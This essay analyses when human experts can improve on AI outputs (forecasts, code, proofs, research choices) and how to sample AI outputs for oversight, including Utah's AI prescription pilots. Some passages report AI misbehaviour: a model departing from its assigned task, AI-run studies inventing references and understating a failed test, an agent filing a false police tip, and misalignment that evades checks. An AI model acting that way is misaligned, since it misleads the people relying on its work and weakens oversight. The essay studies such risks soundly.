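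In 2026, up to early September, a program called HCCA made the best wind-speed forecasts, ahead of both the human forecasters and DeepMind. HCCA combines several models and corrects each for its past biases, which is much of what a human reviewer would try to do.

An expert's advantage over an AI model can be short-lived. In 2025, for example, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but greatly underestimated wind speeds. Anyone who knew this could have raised its wind forecasts before a storm arrived, so the model was not epistemically efficient relative to them. In August 2026, the centre introduced an automatic correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction covers only the version that makes a single forecast, so Lowry advised readers to keep expecting the version that produces a range of forecasts to underestimate wind speeds.

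### Record heat and the direction of error

In April 2026, specialists seemed to have found another failure with a known direction. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still ‘outperform AI’ for extreme weather forecasts*, reported on a study led by Zhongwei Zhang that tested three AI weather models on records broken in 2020, including about 160,000 local heat records. Two of the AI models were better overall than a leading physics-based model, which calculates the weather from physical equations, but all three were worse on the heat records. Their forecasts were generally too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold ones, and the errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin.

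The study selected days by what happened on them, which a forecaster can't do in advance, so its result doesn't show that forecasters should raise an AI model's temperatures whenever a heatwave approaches. Suppose the local record is 39°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40. The best single forecast is the average, 38. This forecast is 2 degrees too low on the days that break the record, but its errors average zero over all days. A forecaster who always added 2 degrees would be right on the record days and too high by 2 or 4 degrees on the others.

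Developers trained these models to minimise squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average would look more wrong on more extreme days.

Scoring only the record days also rewards a model that predicts too many records, since its false alarms aren't counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods. The physics-based model tended to score better when only observed records counted, and the AI models generally did better when false alarms counted too. Most of the AI models' errors were missed records, while most of the physics-based model's were false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons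 of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after statistical recalibration, AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble of many possible forecasts instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on weather from 2022. The last column below shows the number of records observed divided by the number the ensemble predicted three days ahead.

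| | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed / records predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, after statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |

The last column is more useful to a forecaster because it covers all days, not just those with records. In these results, only the physics-based model had a large, correctable bias. Records occurred about one and a half times as often as it predicted, so raising its probabilities would have helped, although the standard correction went too far. The AI models had little overall bias to correct, but a specialist might still find a bias in a particular region or type of weather.

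Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles predicted record heat and cold better than the physics-based ensemble at almost every forecast range. But they report that the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme record-breaking heat too often rather than too rarely. They looked at events that exceeded the record by a wider margin and mainly checked forecasts against a different reconstruction of past weather. They also show that changing the reconstruction can reverse a ranking of models, so a specialist who says which way a model is biased needs to specify which data would confirm it.

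The AI models' lead on wind shrank for larger records and longer forecasts, so specialists may have more to add in those cases. All of these ensemble results come from a single year. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, warn that one or a few years is a short test for weather models.

### Quiz teams that improved on their AI partners

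The clearest case of people improving accuracy comes from a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose two AI partners for each round. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw both AIs' answers and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
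| One of the two AIs, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Even a perfect method of choosing between the two AIs would have scored four points less than the teams did, so the players must have contributed their own knowledge. They kept 98% of their correct first answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94% of the time when they needed one. They also sometimes worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

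The conditions favoured teamwork. Question writers targeted the weaknesses of both people and AI, and the AI partners used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partners' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and each could join only one team per round. A team that could always use the best partner might have gained little from its own knowledge.

The tournament also tested predictions that teams made before an AI answered. On questions where players raced to answer first, an AI partner could answer on its own, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute a partner for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their partners on, and that these teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. Teams muted more on music and spatial reasoning, where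 the AIs were weaker. This is evidence that people can learn which topics an AI will fail on, though muting doesn't require predicting failure on any one question.

The teams took time to learn, and 73% of their muting came later than it should have. They also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, with the share of correct choices rising from 27% to 75% as the tournament went on. Choices based on the AIs' stated confidence were right only 52% of the time.

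### Results by domain

The table compares each group's final answers with the AI's own. Only the hurricane results come from forecasts that people issued as part of their jobs.

| Domain | Who can override | Effect on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks with generative AI | Participants in experiments | Worse than the better of people or AI alone | 171 results, which vary widely |
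| Medical images, reviews, fake videos, rearrest | Doctors and other participants | About 3.5 points worse after seeing advice, about level with separate judgments | Ten datasets, but a rough calculation and simulated tie-breaks |
| Sleep recordings | Sleep specialists | Better than specialists alone, no clear gain over the AI | One experiment with eight specialists |
| Hurricane tracks | National Hurricane Center | Worse than DeepMind's model at many lead times | Real forecasts from one full season and part of another |
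| Hurricane wind speeds | National Hurricane Center | About level with DeepMind's model | The same seasons |
| Record heat | Nobody in these studies | Unknown, with little overall bias to correct in the newer AI models | One year of weather, no human forecasts |
| Trivia | Teams of experienced players | Four points better than a perfect choice between two AIs | One set of players, older models, questions written to exploit weaknesses |

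## Human improvements on AI code, proofs and research decisions

An expert can keep most of an AI's code, proof or experiment plan and improve part of it, whereas a forecaster who overrides a predicted hurricane track replaces the whole prediction. If the expert's version serves the AI's goal better, the AI was not instrumentally efficient relative to that expert.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

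A maintainer decides which changes to accept, or merge, into a shared software project. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around that decision. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. An agent gets a copy of the project and one issue to fix. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, the grading combines tests that the agent can't see with the maintainer's criteria, such as whether the change breaks other features or ignores the project's conventions.

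The newest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), scores a change by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. This score doesn't measure the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. The average would be about 49% if half the changes failed a blocking criterion and scored zero while the other half scored 98%, or if every change passed the blocking criteria and met about half of the others by weight. Because no change can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of the changes must have passed every blocking criterion.

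A zero means that the change has a fault the project's maintainer wouldn't accept. The criteria cover bugs, style, the quality of the tests and whether the change does more than the issue asked for. The maintainer may also know more about the project than the agent does, rather than being more skilled. Cognition writes that models have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing a change's long-term effects. A maintainer who knows that the project will soon drop a feature can improve on code that relies on it, but the agent might have written the better version itself if someone had told it about the plan. A fairer test of skill would give the same issue to an experienced programmer from outside the project and grade both changes by the same criteria.

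The room for improvement also depends on how demanding the maintainers are. For version 2.0, Cognition made the criteria stricter and the tasks larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
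| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The two leaders lost about 10 points, and the others lost 19 to 26. Nobody could have predicted from the first column alone that SWE-2 would fall from third place to last.

When a computer can measure how well code meets its goal, such as running faster, the comparison doesn't depend on a maintainer's standards. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators deleted each paper's main contribution from the code released with 48 computer science papers. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write code that performed better than what was deleted. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

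On the other 20 tasks, Opus 5.5 didn't beat code that people had already written. The researchers probably spent far longer than five hours on their code, but this matters less here than it would in a contest of speed, because the question is whether a person can find something better. The 28 tasks where the agent did beat the human code don't settle that question, because the researchers wrote their code without seeing the agent's, and some of them might now be able to improve on it.

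### A proof that experts shortened and extended

Once a computer has checked a theorem's proof, nobody can correct the theorem, but people can still look for a shorter proof or a stronger theorem. A result from October 2026 shows how much room for improvement there can be. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too.

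*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively, with an algorithm Claude had discovered. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. During a session with no human input, the model instead found an algorithm that undermines the assumption behind them.

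Both problems reduce to multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) and reading selected entries of the result. Suppose the first matrix has N rows and D columns, the second has D rows and N columns, and the user wants N²/√D entries of the product. Calculating them one at a time takes about N²√D steps, while calculating the whole product takes at least N². The new algorithm starts from a 1982 method that splits a multiplication into many smaller ones, and skips those that aren't needed for the selected entries. These entries share so much of the remaining work that the published version takes only about N²/D^0.063 steps when D is small enough.

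Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm but presented it differently and changed its numerical parameters. They used known reductions in place of Claude's way of reducing one of the problems to matrix multiplication. They also strengthened the result with a version that prepares the matrices once and can then quickly calculate any single entry on request, and they used this version to refute parts of three more conjectures. They had access to the public version of Claude and used it for writing, figures and checking details, so they didn't make these improvements unaided.

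They also left out some algorithms with slightly better exponents, which they had generated while working with Claude, because these were much more complicated and they wanted the simplest presentation. Other researchers made different choices within weeks. The last column of the table compares each method with n² steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, which are enormous for the first method.

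| | Exponent for 3SUM | Use of AI | Steps compared with n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 1.9992 | Claude found the core algorithm | 99% |
| Karingula and Lovett, 14 October | below 2, not optimised | a swarm of agents explored proofs under the authors' direction | – |
| Public leaderboard, 21 October | about 1.921 | no human-written explanation | 34% |
| Chan and colleagues, 17 November | 1.965 | ChatGPT obtained the results, people rewrote the proofs | 62% |

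Karingula and Lovett (2026) accepted weaker exponents to get a simpler argument in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. They cut the explanation of the matrix algorithm from about 18 pages to 7, according to Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. Chan and colleagues then solved 3SUM in about five pages without matrix multiplication. Their 3SUM method is randomised and has a small chance of error, while the one Alman and Vassilevska Williams published is always right.

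Whether these count as improvements under the instrumental test depends on the goal. Nobody had asked Claude for a short proof, or even for a 3SUM algorithm, so a shorter proof doesn't show that Claude pursued its own goal badly. The same applies to the ChatGPT proofs that Chan and colleagues found "complicated and difficult to digest" and rewrote from scratch. In a proper test, researchers would ask the model for the simplest proof it can find, let it revise its answer, and then ask experts to simplify it further.

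The case shows that experts may be able to improve a result they could not have found. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Some specialists had known the algebraic half of the shorter solution since 2010, according to Chan and colleagues, who write that they would not have seriously tried it on 3SUM without the AI's more complicated solution to start from.

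Experts could also partly predict where the improvements would come. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote that the exponents could certainly be lower, and that one way to lower them was to improve the reductions, which lose much of the saving. Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172*, soon offered reductions without that loss. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were less optimistic about k-SUM, which asks whether k of the given numbers add up to zero. For k of four or more, they thought the lack of a certain kind of reduction was a major obstacle to faster algorithms. By 17 November, Chan and colleagues had a faster algorithm for every odd k.

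### Choosing which experiments to run

The strongest result for AI over experts concerns decisions rather than finished products. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 experts for comparison. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the result depended on the model's choices and not on its programming ability. Researchers often call skill at making these choices "research taste". *TastyBench* describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same computing.

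Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it needed about 43% as much to get equally far. The best attempt is a harder standard than the average expert, and the best of several attempts usually owes something to luck. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best expert attempts only three or four months before becoming 2.3 times as efficient.

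Experts can be better at one of the eight tasks even if the single ratio for all eight favors the model. If the 2.3 figure is a geometric mean, the model could be three times as efficient as the best expert on seven tasks and only 0.36 times as efficient on the eighth (3⁷ × 0.36 ≈ 2.3⁸).

Experts may be able to improve on the work of a model that outperforms them on every task. Suppose an expert working alone uses 100 hours of computing to solve a problem and the model uses 43. The expert then reads the model's plan and notices that one 5-hour experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations being tested. Skipping it would reduce the model's total to 38 hours. The expert couldn't have matched the model alone, but has found a better strategy than the model's, so the model isn't instrumentally efficient relative to this expert. Jaffe and Sherburn can't detect such improvements because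 they compare the experts' own attempts with the model's.

Models have done less well at judging which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. On the 92 pairs where they had strong preferences, Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The standard error on the model's score is about 5 points, so the 17-point gap with human researchers is probably real.

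Agreement with researchers doesn't show that a model chose the better project, because nobody ran the competing projects to see which was more informative. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that people seem to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that researchers could improve a model's choice of project, and it tested an earlier model than *TasteVal* did.

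### An experiment that would decide it

Choosing experiments for a set task comes closest of the three kinds of work to instrumental efficiency, because the AI beat even the best expert attempts. Code is furthest from it, because maintainers can still identify faults in much of what the best models write. Proofs are harder to place, because experts improved the 3SUM result quickly, but mostly with AI help and often towards goals that Claude didn't have.

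Letting experts edit the model's research plans would test the leading case directly. Each time the model proposes an experiment, an expert would see the plan and all the results so far, and could suggest a change before it runs. The testers would save the project's state and continue it twice, once with the model's choice and once with the expert's. The same coding agent would run both copies, and the model would make all the later decisions in each. The better choice would be the one whose copy reached a stated result with less computing.

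The design needs a control, because almost any plan benefits from a second look. In a third copy, the model would review its own proposal with no time limit. If its revision did as well as the expert's, the first plan could have been improved without the expert. Testers should also try experts with and without AI help of their own.

If experts' changes truly won 60% of the disputes that had a clear winner, such an experiment would need about 150 of those disputes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% level. Experts should also record how sure they are of each change before it runs, because the confident changes might win more often, as the imaginary doctor's confident overrides did.

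## Human oversight when failures are hard to foresee

An expert can go through one research project step by step, but nobody can read every answer from a system that produces thousands a day. Someone has to choose which answers to check, and the number of errors they find depends on how well they can predict where the errors are.

### Where to spend 500 checks

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 500 and recognises every error among them.

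| How the reviewer chooses | Error rate among checked outputs | Errors found on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 5 | 95 |
| By predictions with a lift of 4 (four times the overall error rate) | 4% | 20 | 80 |
| By apparent difficulty, if hard-looking outputs have half the usual error rate | 0.5% | 2.5 | 97.5 |

In the last row, the system's errors are mostly among items that look easy, so the reviewer would find more of them by choosing items at random. If errors are unrelated to how hard the items are for humans, as Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, choosing the hardest-looking items finds about five errors, the same as choosing at random.

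A lift of 4 is good. On Li and colleagues' everyday questions, a reviewer could do slightly better, but only by already knowing that models forget to bring objects along. A reviewer with a lift of 4 still misses 80 of the 100 errors, so the overall error rate falls only from 1% to 0.8%. Finding half of the errors would take this reviewer 1,250 checks, compared with 5,000 at random.

Predicting where errors will occur can also make checking worth the money. If a check costs $2 and 1% of random checks find an error, random checking pays for itself only when the average error does more than $200 of damage. If prediction makes each check four times as likely to find an error (a lift of 4), the threshold falls to $50.

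Reviewers miss errors, and the readers that Steyvers and colleagues tested were hardly better than chance at spotting them. A reviewer who recognises 60% of the errors they look at would find 12 of the 20 errors in a sample selected with a lift of 4, and three of the five in a random sample.

### What a clean sample shows

Random checks find few errors, but they can show how common errors are. If each output has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

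p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, then, 500 clean checks rule out an error rate above about 0.6%. A single error among the 500 would raise the limit to about 0.9%. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, 500 clean checks are worth 300 perfect ones, and the limit is 1%.

Targeted checks can't set an upper limit on the overall error rate. Suppose a reviewer checks the 500 most suspicious of 10,000 outputs and finds 20 errors. If these are the only errors, the overall rate is 0.2%. If the reviewer's suspicions are no better than chance, the overall rate is about 4%. Finding no errors is just as ambiguous, because the system may be very good or the reviewer may be checking the wrong outputs.

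A reviewer can split the 500 checks to get some of both benefits. The table assumes the same 1% error rate, a lift of 4 for the targeted checks, and no overlap.

| Random checks | Targeted checks | Errors found on average | Limit on the error rate if the random checks are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 200 | 11 | 1% |
| 100 | 400 | 17 | 3% |
| 0 | 500 | 20 | none |

The random checks also test the reviewer's predictions. If suspicious outputs are wrong no more often than randomly chosen ones, the reviewer should stop relying on suspicion. A random check can also reveal a kind of error nobody had thought of, which the reviewer can then look for.

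A clean record applies only to the version of the system that was checked, since an update can bring new errors. If a company replaces the model after 300 of the 500 checks, only the last 200 count as evidence about the new version, and the upper limit on its error rate rises to 1.5%. The company can make up for some of the lost evidence by running the new version on inputs that reviewers have already marked, as long as nobody used those inputs to train or adjust it.

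### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot programme that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 loosens its checks in stages. In it, an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, which the company says no US state regulator had authorised before. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the process based on the company's announcement. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

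| Patients | What physicians do | Limit on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | depends on the number of patients |

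The 0.6% limit is calculated from all 500 patients together. But in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, refers to the "next approximately 500 patients", which would bring the total to about 600 and lower the limit to 0.5%.

The programme doesn't require a clean record, however. To loosen the checks, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements among the first 100 patients would meet the agreement target, but would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. A system whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of meeting the target by luck. (A disagreement isn't always an error, since two treatments may both be reasonable.)

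Disagreements are likely, judging by an older Utah pilot in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. That rate would miss Nolla's target, although renewing a blood-pressure drug differs from treating acne. The figure comes from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

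Doctronic's case also shows why it matters which outputs a sample covers. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and finding no errors among them would be almost no evidence about any particular drug. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Finding no errors in those would put an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate for each class.

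### Harms that 500 patients would not reveal

A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500 patients. For a harm that affects one in 10,000, the chance is 95%. A serious allergic reaction or a dangerous skin disease that looks like acne in photographs could be this rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a case.

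Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the system made no errors and the cases resembled the patients in Utah, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.03%. But he gave no error count, and a test on stored cases can't show how a patient reacts to a cream.

Problems confined to a small group are also easy to miss. If the system handles one skin tone badly and 5% of patients have it, only 25 of the first 500 will belong to that group. Even if physicians find no errors among those 25, the error rate for the group could be as high as 11%.

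Physicians may miss an error for the same reason that the system made it. If a patient forgets to mention a pregnancy or another medicine, a physician who works from the same questionnaire and photographs as the system can approve the same wrong prescription. A review within a week will also miss harms that take months to develop. Nolla asks patients to check in weekly, which should catch some of these harms, but only if patients keep answering and recognise what is wrong.

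After the first 500 patients, the monthly sample will be an unreliable way to detect ordinary errors. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A random 10% sample would contain one wrong prescription on average, and would contain none about 35% of the time. The review of every escalation and side effect adds targeted checks to the random ones, so this part of the plan is a mix of the kind described above. However, the targeted checks start only after a problem has appeared, so they find harm sooner but don't prevent it.

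Nolla has its own reasons to look for errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. It also makes Nolla responsible for monitoring and lets outside auditors receive de-identified patient data for statistical validation. KSL reports that Nolla sends the state monthly figures on patients served and their outcomes.

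### Delegating by the cost of an error

Much of the pilot's safety comes from its narrow scope. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The system can prescribe only topical treatments, and KSL reports that clinicians handle all other drugs. These limits make most errors less harmful, though they don't make errors easier to predict.

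An output is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, is more than the cost of the check. The table applies this rule to a check that costs $5 and catches every error.

| Cost of an error | Check if the chance of error is above | Clean random checks needed to show that it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | about 30 |
| $500 | 1% | about 300 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

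The organisation that faces $50,000 errors will have to check everything for a long time before it has grounds to stop. If the model changes every few months, the organisation may never have those grounds. It could instead reduce the cost of errors, for example by delaying an AI system's payments for a day so that someone can cancel any mistaken ones.

Similarly, when Pacchiardi and colleagues required an error rate below 5%, none of their assessors could identify more than a small share of questions as safe. People can therefore delegate a good deal based on a forecast if they can tolerate a few errors, but very little otherwise.

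### Delegating by predicted success

Within a single type of task, organisations can still use forecasts to decide which outputs to check first. Assessors work best on familiar tasks, so an organisation with thousands of marked answers could build one for its own work. An organisation without marked answers may be able to ask a specialist instead, as the expert ratings in Sehwag and colleagues' study suggest.

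It is safer to use either kind of forecast to decide which outputs to check first than to decide which to skip. A reviewer who never checks outputs with a high predicted chance of success won't find out if the forecasts stop working, which is another reason to check some outputs at random.

### Delegating by ease of checking

People don't need to predict an AI system's failures when they can check its output easily and reliably. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, but mathematicians didn't have to guess which lines might be wrong, because a computer could check every one. Claude's advice on which hypothesis to study next might be easier to read but much harder to verify.

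People often misjudge how well they can check. In Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' experiment, people checked answers reliably only for easy additions and some anagrams. An organisation can test its reviewers by adding known errors to the work they review and counting how many they find. If they find 30%, an organisation that delegates a task to AI and relies on their review is accepting most of the errors.

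### Delegating by type of task

Users can also divide a job and give the model only the parts that suit it. Morris and colleagues think a profile of the model's practical skills would help users choose those parts. Where safety is at stake, they suggest comparing models with experts rather than average adults. They also note that a profile of the model alone could mislead a user whose system includes a calculator or a search engine.

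The most direct test of dividing the work comes from social science. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out statistical studies on four datasets. In one arrangement, the model did everything without human intervention, including writing the analysis code. In the other, the model proposed questions, criticised study designs and interpreted results, while fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics. A person had to approve the research question, the study design and publication. Three experts then looked for critical defects in the results.

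Defects were found in 72 of the 100 studies that the model ran alone and in 16 of the 100 that used divided work and human approval. Invented references or evidence were the main defect in 21 of the studies the model ran alone and in three of those with divided work and human approval.

The 16% should be interpreted cautiously because Zhu and colleagues did not count a study as a failure if the person refused to publish it, so a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of 0%. Of the 100 studies with human approval, 35 fell short of the experts' standard for showing cause and effect. At least 19 of those did not count as failures, presumably because somebody had stopped them. Even if all 35 were counted, the rate would still be much lower than 72%. The experts weren't told which arrangement each study came from, but they could have inferred it when a record ended with a person's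 refusal, since only one arrangement allowed that.

A human checkpoint can stop a failure that nobody predicted, as one refusal shows. The model tried to measure how a rural health-insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural people with urban ones. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme, but a test in the fixed code showed that the groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The model's early drafts understated this. The person at the last checkpoint saw the test result and refused to approve the paper.

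### Whether the people or the code made the difference

A smaller experiment separated the two changes, with 20 studies in each cell. The figures are failure rates.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 studies failed with human approval and 21 of 40 failed without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, since 11 of 40 studies failed with it and 23 of 40 failed without it. The experiment therefore supports moving work from the model to fixed code, where fixed code can do it, more strongly than it supports adding human checkpoints, even though the scoring favoured the checkpoints.

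Zhu and colleagues expected checkpoints to help most on the datasets least familiar to the model. As a rough measure of familiarity, they used each dataset's number of search results in PubMed, an index of medical research.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, model alone | Failures, divided work and human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
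| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 2 | 88% | 16% |

The gain was largest for the Qing registers, at 72 points. But it was smallest for the retirement study, which is less familiar than the two datasets above it, so the evidence that gains are larger on unfamiliar data comes from one obscure dataset, with 25 studies in each cell. It still suggests giving unfamiliar material more attention, as would a user who learned from Gans's model that errors are larger far from known answers.

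Their theory includes a formula for dividing a supervisor's attention on one step of the work. A share λ goes to a checkpoint for that step and the rest to general oversight of the project. The best share is

λ = ln(χnA / G) / A

where n is the number of candidate outputs the model produces for the step, χ is higher when their quality varies less, and A and G measure how much good attention does at the checkpoint and in general oversight. If χ is 1 and A and G are both 3, a step with one candidate gets no checkpoint, a step with five gets 54% of the attention, and a step with ten gets 77%. The experiment didn't test these shares, since nobody recorded how long people spent at the checkpoints. How familiar the material is drops out of the formula, which divides the attention within a step without saying which steps deserve more of it.

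### Failures found late or not at all

A check is also more useful the sooner it happens. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that it took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip ended up marked as spam, but the delay matters more, because an agent that makes a mistake once a week can make about eight more in two months. A weekly review, like the one Nolla plans for its patients up to the 500th, would usually stop the agent after one or two mistakes.

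Some failures are too rare and too serious for sampling to rule out. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three ways its models could cause a catastrophe, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

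METR had reached a similar verdict on a different subject earlier in the year. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In both cases, METR criticized the strength of the evidence, and the risk could still be low even if the evidence is weak.

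Evidence that a model very rarely takes catastrophic actions is hard to collect. To show with 95% confidence that it does so less than once in a million times, an overseer would need to make about three million checks and find no catastrophic actions. Those checks would count only if the overseer could recognise such an action and the model behaved the same way when nobody was checking.
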